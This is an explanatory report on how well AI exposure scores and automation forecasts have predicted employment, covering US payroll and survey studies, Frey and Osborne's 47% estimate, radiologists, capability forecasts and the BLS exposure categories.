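Capability tests are most directly relevant to the cost saving, which has less influence on the forecast. The review-and-redo formula gives a time saving of 57% for GPT-5.5 on GDPval. If AI cut the cost of every exposed task by that much, the forecast would rise from 0.66% to 1.4% with Acemoglu's other inputs unchanged. Even a 100% saving would raise it to only about 2.5%, as long as AI took over the same tasks.

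In practice, a better test score could raise the first three inputs at once. An AI that can do more tasks raises the exposed share, and one that saves more money is worth using for more tasks. The forecast could then rise much faster than the score. But bottlenecks within jobs could make the actual effect smaller than forecast, since the formula adds up the savings on each task as if the others didn't matter.

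A more recent forecast by Korinek and colleagues varies the share of the economy AI affects, how often firms use it, and how much each use saves. In their modest scenario for the six years to 2030, AI affects tasks worth 20% of the economy, firms use it in 20% of cases, and productivity rises by 0.7%. In the extreme scenario, AI affects tasks worth 50% of the economy, firms use it in 60% of cases, each use saves much more, and productivity rises by 13.4%. Readers can try their own inputs in the MIT Stone Center's online calculator.

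None of these forecasts gives a number of jobs. A 6.8% gain in productivity could mean that the same people produce more and earn more, or that fewer people produce the same amount. It could also mean large losses in some occupations and gains in others that cancel out. To estimate employment from that gain, a forecaster would need the elasticity of demand for each product, which the formula doesn't include.

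## Whether exposure scores have predicted employment so far

Some exposure scores date from 2023 or earlier, so economists can already compare them with more than three years of employment data. The comparison is fair only if the score existed before the outcome and nobody used employment data to build or adjust it. Someone who rates tasks in 2026 may have read that young customer service staff can't find work, and may rate their tasks as exposed partly for that reason.

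A useful score also has to predict better than simpler facts about a job, such as how cognitive it is, whether people can do it from home, and how sensitive it is to interest rates. If an exposure score predicts job losses no better than the share of workers in an occupation who have a degree, which is easy to look up, it adds nothing, however well it fits the data.

GPT-4's task ratings from March 2023 nearly meet the conditions on timing, but scores based on chatbot records don't, because the records start later. For example, if a firm stopped hiring juniors in 2023 and gave their work to Claude, the records for 2025 would show heavy use of Claude in that occupation. That use would be partly a result of the hiring freeze it seems to predict.

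### US payroll records

The best-known comparison is *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They matched payroll records from ADP, the largest US provider of payroll software, to GPT-4's 2023 ratings with δ at 0.5, and sorted occupations into five groups by exposure. The November 2025 version reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to the least exposed, after controlling for anything that affected a whole firm, such as a drop in sales.

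*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, revised August 2026) tracks between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms up to June 2026. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grown by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in each set of occupations in late 2022, there are now 89 in the exposed occupations and 110 in the others, a gap of 19%. Only about half of that gap comes from jobs lost in the exposed occupations, and the rest comes from growth they missed.

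The gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026 by the newer method, which doesn't adjust for differences between firms. The earlier 16% figure does adjust for them, so it isn't directly comparable with the 19%. The later months are the closest thing to a real forecast in this research, because the economists had already chosen the score and the age group when they first published in August 2025. But the gap would also have widened if an earlier trend had continued, whatever its cause.

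Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment across all ages grew by about 6% in the whole sample and about 4% in the most exposed group, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no widespread displacement. The gap among young workers arose mainly because firms hired fewer of them, since exposed young workers didn't leave or lose their jobs more often than before. Base pay differs little between exposed and unexposed occupations, but the records leave out bonuses and shares.

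The fall in employment among young workers is concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks. For 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 points lower for each standard deviation increase in automated use, and this effect shrinks steadily with age. Use that assists workers had no clear effect on young workers' employment and was associated with slightly higher employment among workers over 40. Brynjolfsson and colleagues regard this pattern as their most direct evidence that AI is involved. It is also the part of their evidence that relies on records from 2025 and later, so it doesn't meet the conditions for a fair test.

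### Rival explanations

The table shows how the estimated gap changes when the comparison accounts for other features of an occupation. Each figure is the change in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed group relative to the least exposed, from November 2022 to June 2026.

| Other features taken into account | Relative change in employment |
|---|---|
| None | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
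| Whether the work is possible from home | −17 points |
| Share of job adverts offering remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points |
| Interest rates, remote adverts and degrees together | −8 points |

The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, and higher rates tend to reduce hiring. But *Canaries in the Coal Mine* reports that exposed occupations are, if anything, less sensitive to interest rates than others such as construction, and that the gap kept widening after rates peaked. The paper acknowledges, however, that its measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020, which mostly affected goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rise affected offices.

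Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, but this seems to explain little of the gap, which is almost the same when computer occupations are excluded and only slightly smaller when technology firms are excluded.

Remote work is harder to dismiss as an alternative explanation. It may make beginners more expensive to train, and occupations that allow it are often exposed to AI. Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and employment weakens considerably after accounting for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis as closely as they could on the payroll data, and exposure still predicted a fall in the share of new hires who were young. They attribute the disagreement to the different data, since Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job adverts.

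The pandemic explanation is that exposed occupations boomed in 2020, when office staff could work from home, and have been returning to normal since. The most exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to the least exposed from 2018–19 to mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss had reversed the boom by November 2022, so the other 17 need a different explanation. The November 2025 version said that exposure hadn't meaningfully predicted young workers' employment in earlier years. The revision is more cautious and lists the earlier trends as a reason not to attribute the gap to AI.

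Controlling for education reduces the estimate most, cutting it in half and leaving it only weakly significant. Adding controls for interest rates and remote work makes it statistically indistinguishable from zero. The revision also compares occupations with similar levels of education. Where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, exposed occupations lost young workers while unexposed ones gained them, and the difference extends to workers aged up to 30, so education can't explain the whole pattern. Where more than 70% have a degree, employment of young workers fell overall and exposure made much less difference, but hardly any of these occupations have low exposure, so there is little to compare with.

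A government statistic on degrees can already predict about half of what the exposure score seems to predict, so it matters less to a forecaster whether education is a cause separate from AI or the reason AI affects these jobs.

### Evidence from US surveys

ADP's payroll data overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. From 2022 to 2024, the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed groups of young workers was about 13 points in the payroll data and 2 points in the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's annual survey. The survey's margin of error includes zero. In professional services, information and finance, the gaps are similar, at 23 and 21 points. The results differ in education, health and public administration, where exposed occupations grew faster in the survey. A change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain some of this difference.

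Dominski and colleagues compared their index with the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official US unemployment rate. They used the increase in each occupation's exposure from before chatbots to the AI agents of 2026, because the level also reflects lasting features of office work. From early 2023 to early 2026, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for each standard deviation of that increase. One standard deviation is roughly the difference between office support and computer occupations. Total employment did not change significantly.

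The models rated the tasks in 2026, after the outcomes, so Dominski and colleagues repeated the analysis with GPT-4's ratings and an index by Felten, Raj and Seamans, both from 2023. The decline was slightly larger, at about 10 and 9 log points (roughly per cent), so hindsight in the ratings doesn't explain it. A test on the years from 2018 to 2022 found no such decline. Controlling for the change in remote work hardly altered the result, but also controlling for its level cut the decline by up to about half. Comparisons ending in 2025 show a decline of only 3% to 5%, so the 8% decline depends on the first two quarters of 2026.

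The same 2023 GPT-4 ratings are also associated with young workers' losses in the 2001 and 2008–09 recessions, which AI can't have caused. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses employers' records from 21 US states to measure how much more young workers fell behind in exposed industries than workers aged 35 to 44 did. The gap was about 16% between 2022 and late 2025, compared with about 15% around the 2001 recession and about 18% around the 2008–09 recession.

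In both recessions, exposed industries also cut older workers, but this time older workers' employment held up. Meng and Chen also found that the recent gap is unusually large compared with years without a downturn, which fits Dominski and colleagues' test on 2018 to 2022. The scores seem to mark jobs where beginners suffer when hiring slows. AI may be one reason hiring slowed this time, but the scores alone can't show that.

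### Unemployment and evidence from other countries

Studies disagree about whether unemployment has risen more or less among workers exposed to AI. Eckhardt and Goldschlag's *AI and Jobs: The Final Word (Until the Next One)*, published in 2025 by the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organisation, sorted workers by Felten, Raj and Seamans' older index. Between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed fifth and by 0.94 points in the least exposed fifth. Four other measures gave broadly similar results, but two of them, both rated by language models, showed unemployment rising 0.2 to 0.3 points more for exposed workers than for everyone else.

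In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, Kaymak (2026) reports the opposite for the period since late 2022. Unemployment rose more in exposed occupations, especially among the young, because people took longer to find new jobs, not because they left or lost their old ones faster. The later period and the choice of exposure measure may each explain part of the difference. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, compared with earlier summers or with other groups. Unemployment was somewhat higher where remote work was more available.

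Dominski and colleagues explain that unemployment by occupation is a poor measure of a hiring freeze, because the survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. A graduate who wanted to become an analyst but never got a first job doesn't count as an unemployed analyst. The number of young analysts can therefore fall while their unemployment rate stays the same. Dominski and colleagues found this pattern among workers under 30.

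Denmark offers a more direct test, because researchers there know which workplaces use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records up to December 2024. Employment of young people fell in several of these occupations, as in the US. But it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at those that didn't. Chatbot use could account for at most about a quarter of the fall in young workers' share of jobs. Chatbots are also unlikely to have changed average earnings or hours by more than 2%, even though many workers reported saving time.

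This result weakens the case that AI caused the decline by replacing young workers at the firms that use it. It doesn't cover firms that stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later, a possibility Humlum and Vestergaard mention. The data also end before AI agents became common. Meng and Chen cite a US study that found the opposite result, with firms that adopted AI hiring fewer juniors. That study identified adopters from their job adverts, and Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that adverts reliably show who uses chatbots.

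*Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for France's central bank by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Fewer permanent contracts ended, too, and firms that used AI intensively had no fewer employees than others. The Korea Times' *AI-exposed sectors see sharp drop in youth employment* (2026) reports that a study by South Korea's central bank found a fall in youth employment in exposed sectors. In Britain, Henseke and colleagues found a fall in adverts for exposed jobs, but it disappeared once they allowed for remote work. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy, cites other research that found less hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in Britain.

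| Study | Data | Period | Result for more exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, November 2025 | US payroll records (ADP) | late 2022 to September 2025 | ages 22–25: 16% relative fall, allowing for firm-level changes |
| *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, August 2026 | US payroll records (ADP) | November 2022 to June 2026 | ages 22–25: 19% gap; older workers: no comparable gap |
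| Dominski and colleagues | Current Population Survey | early 2023 to early 2026 | under 30: about 8% fewer per standard deviation; all ages: no significant change |
| Meng and Chen | employers' records, 21 US states | 2022 to late 2025 | ages 22–24: about 16% fall relative to older workers |
| Eckhardt and Goldschlag | US unemployment rates | 2022 to early 2025 | +0.30 points, against +0.94 for the least exposed |
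| Kaymak | US unemployment | since late 2022 | larger rise, especially for the young |
| Fairlie and Wu | Current Population Survey | summer 2026 against earlier summers | recent graduates in general: no significant rise in unemployment |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish surveys and official records | to December 2024 | chatbot users' earnings and hours: no average effect above 2% |
| Bergeaud and colleagues | French permanent contracts | since late 2022 | young people: larger fall in hires; total employment no different at firms that use AI intensively |
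| Henseke and colleagues | British job adverts | after 2022 | about 13% further fall; about zero allowing for remote work |

### Agreement with official projections

As a different kind of evidence for Anthropic's observed exposure, Massenkoff and McCrory compared it with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections of each occupation's employment in 2034. For every 10 percentage points of observed exposure, projected growth is about 0.6 points lower. At that rate, the occupation of the analyst in the earlier example, with an observed exposure of about 28%, would be projected to grow about 1.7 points less over ten years than an unexposed one.

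But this is only agreement between two forecasts, since the projections aren't outcomes. If the Bureau and Anthropic are both wrong about customer service, for instance, their figures will still match. The two forecasts aren't fully independent either. The Bureau's economists consider technology too, as they did for bank tellers, so both forecasts may reflect the same widely held view about which jobs computers will change. The link is also weak, and it describes a slow change over a decade, whereas the payroll data show a 19% gap among young workers after less than four years.

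A test of observed exposure would have to compare today's scores with employment in 2027 and later. Massenkoff and McCrory also looked at recent employment data, and Dominski and colleagues list that study among those that found little effect on workers as a whole.

### Ranking, size and sign by age

Exposure scores have predicted employment changes best for workers under 30, though they mainly separate the more exposed occupations from the rest. In the payroll data, young workers' employment rose in about 60% of the least exposed occupations and about 30% of the most exposed. Of the five exposure groups, the two most exposed did clearly worse than the other three, but results did not worsen steadily with exposure among those three.

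Exposure scores have been much less reliable at ranking occupations within the exposed half. Computer and mathematical occupations had the largest increase in exposure on Dominski and colleagues' index, but they account for only about 2% of the estimated decline among workers under 30. Office support accounts for 42%, and customer service representatives alone for about a quarter. Exposure and a dozen workforce characteristics together explain only about 8% of the differences between occupations in how young workers' employment changed. Some of the unexplained difference is noise, because the survey interviews few young people in any one occupation, but a careers adviser relying on the scores could easily be wrong about a particular job.

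For workers over 30, exposure scores haven't predicted which occupations would do better or worse in employment. A 24-year-old analyst and a 50-year-old analyst have the same score, so the score couldn't have predicted that one group would fall behind and the other wouldn't. Researchers found that difference in the employment data.

Estimates of the relative fall in employment vary too much to support a forecast, even for young workers. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap in payroll data was six times the gap in the American Community Survey. Using the Current Population Survey, Meng and Chen found a relative fall of about 12% with one method and 2% with another, and the 2% is indistinguishable from zero. The size of the change can't be worked out from exposure scores alone, since a score of 0.5 has gone with a large fall in some occupations and with growth in others. For workers of all ages,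 Dominski and colleagues estimate a fall of about 2% per standard deviation of exposure, with a margin of error that runs from a fall of nearly 5% to a rise of 1%.

Whether higher exposure scores have gone with fewer jobs has depended on workers' age. In most of these datasets, young workers' employment in more exposed occupations fell relative to less exposed ones, but older workers' employment did not. In the payroll data, employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Dominski and colleagues found that exposed occupations gained college graduates aged 30 to 49, although more graduates also became unemployed. The negative relationship for young workers is less certain when the comparison accounts for remote work, as in Britain, or when a different AI model rates the tasks, as Yin and colleagues found for US counties.

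## How earlier forecasts of automation turned out

The employment data since ChatGPT's release cover less than four years, which is too short to judge a forecast for a decade or more. Some older automation forecasts have had more time, and a few have reached their deadlines.

### Frey and Osborne's 47%

The best-known of these forecasts, *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". It covered 702 occupations with about 138 million jobs, so 47% meant about 65 million.

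With a group of machine-learning researchers, Frey and Osborne read the O\*NET descriptions of 70 occupations and judged whether computer-controlled equipment could do all of each occupation's tasks if enough data were available. They labelled 37 as automatable and the other 33 as not. They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to predict these labels from nine O\*NET ratings, such as manual dexterity, originality and negotiation. The classifier gave every occupation a probability of automation, and they counted every job in an occupation as high risk if that probability was at least 0.7.

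Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the 70 occupations and comparing its results with their labels for the other half. Given one occupation they had labelled automatable and one they hadn't, it ranked the first as more automatable about 89% of the time. This shows that the labels were consistent, but not that they were right.

Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, doubt many of the labels. Frey and Osborne counted accountants as fully automatable, although accountants interview staff and advise managers. The experts labelled jobs on the assumption that the data were available, even though collecting information is an important part of many of them. Frey and Osborne also gave little reason for choosing their nine ratings from the 246 that O\*NET offers.

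Frey and Osborne wrote that they made no attempt to forecast changes in the mix of occupations, but also that machines were likely to replace workers "relatively soon" in occupations with a high probability of automation. In *Automation and the future of work*, a later reply to critics from the Oxford Martin School, they said that the study "wasn't even a prediction" and implied nothing about the pace of automation. On that reading, the 47% figure has no deadline, so no change in employment could prove it wrong. Many readers took the study as a forecast anyway. Coelli and Borland list studies that used its probabilities to predict job losses in countries from Australia to South Africa, and in 40 developing countries.

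The method also treats everyone in an occupation alike. Suppose 60 of 100 analysts spend much of their time with shop owners and the other 40 only fill in spreadsheets. If the occupation's probability of automation is 0.75, all 100 count as high risk. In a 2016 paper for the OECD, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn started from Frey and Osborne's probabilities but used a survey of what individual workers do. They put only 9% of US jobs at high risk.

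The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives a real example of the same problem. Some estimates of the jobs threatened by self-driving trucks use a category of three million drivers. Only 1.7 million of them drive heavy trucks, and some of those, such as cement truck drivers, don't make the long motorway trips that suit the technology best.

The 9% estimate looks more sensible than the 47% estimate, but employment data haven't confirmed it either. It relies on the same 70 labels, and it is also an estimate of what machines could do, with no date attached.

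### What happened to the high-risk jobs

Total US employment rose from 147.7 million in 2013 to 170.0 million in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The total number of jobs therefore did not collapse, but the occupations that Frey and Osborne marked as high risk could still have lost many jobs while other occupations grew.

High-risk occupations did slightly worse than others. ITIF's *Oops, the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022) compared the probabilities with job changes from 2013 to the end of 2021 and found a correlation of 0.26 between higher risk and job loss, which accounts for about 7% of the variation in job change between occupations. Employment of insurance underwriters, which ITIF lists as the highest-risk occupation, grew by 16.4%, while employment of recreational therapists, the lowest-risk occupation, fell by 8.9%.

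Coelli and Borland looked at US employment from 2013 to 2018. After they accounted for whether an occupation's work was routine and whether it was manual or cognitive, Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities didn't help explain which occupations grew or shrank.

The most recent check, *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), covers 2019 to 2024. It matched the probabilities to 70 occupations from Tomlinson and colleagues' lists of the jobs most and least suited to AI.

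| Risk in 2013 | Occupations | Average change in employment | Average change in pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.7 or more) | 36 | −3% | +26% |
| Moderate (0.3 to 0.7) | 18 | −6% | +21% |
| Low (below 0.3) | 16 | +8% | +22% |

The low-risk occupations did best, as one would expect from the probabilities. The averages count each occupation equally, so a small one can change them a lot. Employment of fashion and other models, a high-risk occupation, rose by 131%. Without them, the high-risk group's average would be a fall of about 6%, the same as the moderate group's. The 70 occupations come from the two extremes of another index, and the period includes the pandemic, so the table can't show how well the probabilities work for the whole economy.

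A forecast can be right for the wrong reason. Frey and Osborne gave telemarketers a 99% probability of automation, and the number of telemarketers fell by about half between 2008 and 2018 and again between 2019 and 2024. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes most of the earlier fall to caller ID and do-not-call registries, so that fall is not good evidence that Frey and Osborne's method works.

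Some of the errors came from overestimating or underestimating the technology. Frey and Osborne called forklifts and cargo-handling vehicles "imminently automatable", yet Broady and colleagues report that the number of people who drive industrial trucks rose by 28% from 2019 to 2024. Frey and Osborne also thought machines were unlikely to take over highly creative occupations in the coming decades. They gave writers a 4% probability of automation, mathematicians 5% and editors 6%, but all three are now on Tomlinson and colleagues' list of the occupations most suited to AI.

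Slow adoption and rising demand explain other forecasting errors. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that robot vacuum cleaners went on sale in 2002 and that vacuuming is a meaningful part of a housekeeper's work, but employment of maids and housekeepers fell by only 0.3% between 2008 and 2018. In warehouses, online shopping probably created more work than robots replaced, and the number of people who move freight and stock by hand rose by 27.5% over the same period.

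### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said that people should stop training radiologists. He expected deep learning to outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. A paper in a leading radiology journal, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics quotes, gave a similar deadline and said that "in a few years there may be no specialty called radiology". Both forecast periods had ended by 2026.

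The forecasters extrapolated from tests of image recognition, at which computers had improved greatly after 2010. Many papers later reported that AI read medical images as well as radiologists or better, so the forecasters were at least partly right about what AI could do with images.

Forecasts that the number of radiologists would fall were wrong. According to the American Medical Association, the US had 36,493 radiologists in patient care in 2016 and 37,068 in 2019. Their share of all doctors in patient care fell slightly, from 4.35% to 4.26%, but the decline began before Hinton's 2016 forecast. Markus' Academy reports that by July 2026, radiology was among the highest-paid medical specialties and was hiring at record levels.

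Hinton was wrong to infer what would happen to a whole job from AI's performance on one task. Image tests measure how well an AI identifies what is in a scan, but radiologists also talk to patients, advise surgeons and decide difficult cases. Garicano uses radiology as an example of a "strong bundle", a job whose tasks are hard to separate.

The case doesn't show that AI caused the growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists the ageing population, the rules on what insurers pay for scans, and radiologists' retirement rates as strong influences on demand. Without AI, hospitals might have hired even more radiologists. Hinton's forecast was about reading images, so the case also doesn't show that the job is safe from a system that can do the rest of a radiologist's work.

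### Jobs that could move abroad

Before Frey and Osborne estimated how many jobs could be automated, economists had made similar estimates for offshoring. In 2007 Alan Blinder estimated that firms could already move 22% to 29% of US jobs abroad, or would be able to within a decade or two. He didn't estimate how many jobs they would move. According to Frey and Osborne, who based their method partly on his, Blinder read each occupation's O\*NET entry and scored how easily the work could move to another country.

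Blinder admitted that his scores were subjective, but he found that earlier rankings calculated only from O\*NET's standard ratings had errors of their own. They rated lawyers and judges among the easiest jobs to move abroad, and data entry keyers, telephone operators and billing clerks as almost impossible to move. Frey and Osborne tried to avoid both problems by using judgments for 70 occupations and a formula for the rest.

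Since then, US employment has fallen in some occupations where firms moved work abroad and risen in others. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the number of computer programmers in the US fell by 41% between 2008 and 2018, from about 427,000 to 250,000. The Bureau's economists expected the fall to continue, mostly because of offshoring. Much customer service work also moved abroad, yet the number of customer service representatives in the US rose by 32%, or 720,000 jobs. Even a forecaster who knew that firms would move both kinds of work would have been wrong about one of them without also knowing how demand would change.

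The fall in programmers may also partly reflect a change in job titles, because computing occupations as a whole grew strongly. Two occupations are too few to judge Blinder's whole list, but they show that an occupation whose work was easy to move could either lose or gain many jobs.

### Forecasts of what AI can do

Recent forecasts of AI's abilities, by contrast, have mostly been too low. Todd (2026) checked 18 months of them, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The table shows some of the results.

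| What people were forecasting | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
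| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Most forecasters were less optimistic than Todd about both tests, so their errors were larger. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

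Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that in 2022 experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025.

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. Progress sped up in 2024, and a year later he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how benchmark scores grow. When a score doubles at regular intervals, a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as long as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects a score of 10% to rise by another two points will predict 12%, when the trend gives 20%.

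Forecasters could be more accurate about AI's capabilities without predicting dramatic economic change. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and he thinks they were right.

### Whether the errors run in opposite directions

These cases suggest that people underestimate AI's abilities and overestimate its effect on jobs, but several other results don't fit this pattern. If it held, a forecaster could correct for it by raising the expected test scores and lowering the expected job losses.

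Forecasts of AI's abilities haven't always been too low. A July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, cited by Open Philanthropy (2023), found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Expectations for robots were often much too high. After a start-up showed a machine in 2012 that could make 350 hamburgers an hour, some writers thought fast-food employment could fall by 25% to 50% by about 2030. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that it grew by 30% between 2008 and 2018. The recent underestimates mostly concern tests on a computer, where a model can improve without anyone having to build or install anything.

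Employment forecasts have not always overestimated job losses. The Bureau compared its earlier projections with what happened in 27 occupations that well-known works on automation had used as examples.

| Occupation | Projected change, 2008–18 | Actual change, 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Labourers who move freight and stock | −1% | +28% |
| Fast-food and counter workers | +14% | +30% |
| Interpreters and translators | +22% | +49% |
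| Customer service representatives | +18% | +32% |
| Journalists | −6% | −28% |
| Computer programmers | −3% | −41% |
| Telemarketers | −11% | −51% |
| All the examples together | +7.8% | +7.5% |

The total was almost exactly right, but only because large errors for individual occupations cancelled out. The Bureau projected far too few job losses for journalists, programmers and telemarketers. Employment in occupations that older computer technology had already affected grew by 2.7% instead of the projected 7.1%. Most of that shortfall probably had little to do with technology, since overall employment also grew less than projected, by 6.6% instead of 10.1%.

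The Bureau's forecasts differ from Frey and Osborne's partly because of their methods. The Bureau starts from past trends and adjusts them, so it tends to miss sudden changes. Frey and Osborne started from what machines might do, without asking how quickly firms would buy them. For 47% of jobs to disappear within 20 years, employment would have to shrink by more than a quarter in each decade. Between 1999 and 2018, only 9% of jobs were in occupations that shrank at least that fast.

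The cases are also too few to generalize from, and failed forecasts get more attention than correct ones. Hinton's forecast became famous because it failed visibly, whereas a correct forecast that typists would disappear gets little attention. The capability forecasts are more numerous but not independent. An unexpected change of pace in 2024 made most of them wrong in the same direction, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to six. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey that helps track whether AI is speeding up its own development, and questions chosen for that purpose will tend to concern the areas where progress is fastest.

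People who predicted benchmark scores in 2025 mostly guessed too low, while people who predicted the loss of an occupation directly from a machine's abilities mostly expected too much job loss too soon. The second group left out adoption and demand, so a forecast that includes them doesn't have to repeat the error. The two errors also don't cancel out, because an AI that is better than expected could eventually take over the tasks that protected an occupation.

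### Forecasts not yet due

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues date Dario Amodei's warning about junior office jobs to May 2025, so his five years end in May 2030. The part about unemployment is easy to check, because the official US rate would have to reach 10% by then. But an ordinary financial crisis could also push the rate that high, so for a forecast about AI to count as correct, unemployment would also have to rise much more in jobs that firms use AI for than in similar jobs that they don't.

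The other part of the warning, that half of junior office jobs could go, is harder to check because no official statistic counts such jobs. The closest substitute is payroll data on 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups of occupations, where employment fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. At that rate, the loss over Amodei's five years would be about 15%. Employment would have to fall much faster for the forecast to come true, though a loss of 15% or 20% would still be a serious change for young people.

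The warning also came without a probability. Someone who gives an event a one in ten chance isn't wrong just because it doesn't happen, so the warning is hard to score fairly.

Frey and Osborne's "decade or two" runs until 2033 at the latest. The test of their forecast is whether most of the 65 million jobs in the high-risk occupations have disappeared by then. The total number of jobs can't show this, because people who lose one job can find another. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 175.2 million total jobs in 2034, which would be possible whether or not the high-risk jobs disappear.

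Other experts expect AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, according to Gizmodo. Whether that forecast looks right will probably depend on how researchers measure assistance. Todd uses figures in which AI helped with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, while the survey by Bick and colleagues, which measured something different, gave about 20%. Neither figure is a share of hours.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the number of interpreters and translators would grow by 20% from 2019 to 2029, because businesses would need more translation as they traded more widely. Broady and colleagues found that the number had fallen by 9% by 2024. Their data leave out the self-employed, whom the Bureau includes, so freelancers could still make up some of the difference. If they don't, the Bureau will have underestimated job losses in one of the occupations where AI has improved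 most.

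## How governments use exposure scores, and when they mislead

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has long published ten-year job projections. On August 27, 2026 it added a rating of each occupation's exposure to AI as low, moderate, high or very high. BLS intends the rating mainly for people planning a career, but state governments and journalists use it too.

### How BLS sorts occupations into four groups

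BLS combined five existing sets of scores rather than rating jobs itself. Three are theoretical, meaning they estimate what AI could do: Felten, Raj and Seamans' index, Eloundou and colleagues' 2023 task ratings, and ratings by Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues, who had GPT-3.5 Turbo apply Eloundou's rubric to O\*NET's tasks. The other two, Anthropic's observed exposure and Microsoft's applicability score, use records of what people do with AI.

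The five sets use different units, so BLS replaced each score with a percentile rank, the share of occupations that score lower in the same set. Eloundou and colleagues publish six versions of their scores, so BLS used the median of the six ranks. For each occupation, it then took the median of the three theoretical ranks and the median of the two usage ranks. It used a clustering algorithm, which groups items with similar values, to sort 831 occupations into four groups based on these two medians.

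Suppose the analyst who prepares sales forecasts has theoretical ranks of 0.84, 0.80 and 0.78, and usage ranks of 0.70 and 0.60. The medians are 0.80 and 0.65, so the analyst goes into the same category as occupations with similar medians.

Taking the median limits the influence of one unusual source. If the analyst's 0.84 came from Felten, Raj and Seamans' index and fell to 0.30, the theoretical figure would drop only from 0.80 to 0.78. But the other two theoretical sources share a rubric, and when they agree, the third can hardly change the median. Anthropic's score also uses the 2023 ratings as a filter, so three of the five sources depend on the same definition of exposure.

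BLS also had to estimate 211 missing ranks, 5% of the total, from each occupation's other ranks and its broad occupational group. All were in 75 occupations, which on average lacked nearly three of the five sources.

The ranks only compare occupations with each other. If a new AI model doubled every occupation's score, the ranks and categories would stay the same. TechInformed reports that 206 occupations, about a quarter of the total, are in the "very high" group. Some occupations would be in that group even if AI could do very little, so its size doesn't show that AI can do most of the work in a quarter of occupations.

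BLS warns that the categories are relative, and that they don't forecast employment, wages, productivity, adoption or the replacement of workers. They also don't distinguish automation from augmentation, and all five sources treat the parts of a job as independent. The theoretical sources are based on AI from mid-2023 or earlier, and most of the five leave out image and video generation. AI has improved greatly since then, as its rising GDPval scores show. The ranks may now be wrong, because new abilities such as image generation affect some jobs, like graphic design, much more than others.

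BLS's separate job projections assume that technology will progress about as fast as it has in the past, according to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*. BLS economists adjust the projections for AI only where they find convincing evidence, and they have used exposure estimates to decide which occupations to research first. This is a sensible use of a ranking, because a wrong score wastes some research time but doesn't go straight into the job figures.

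### The 2023 ratings in international policy

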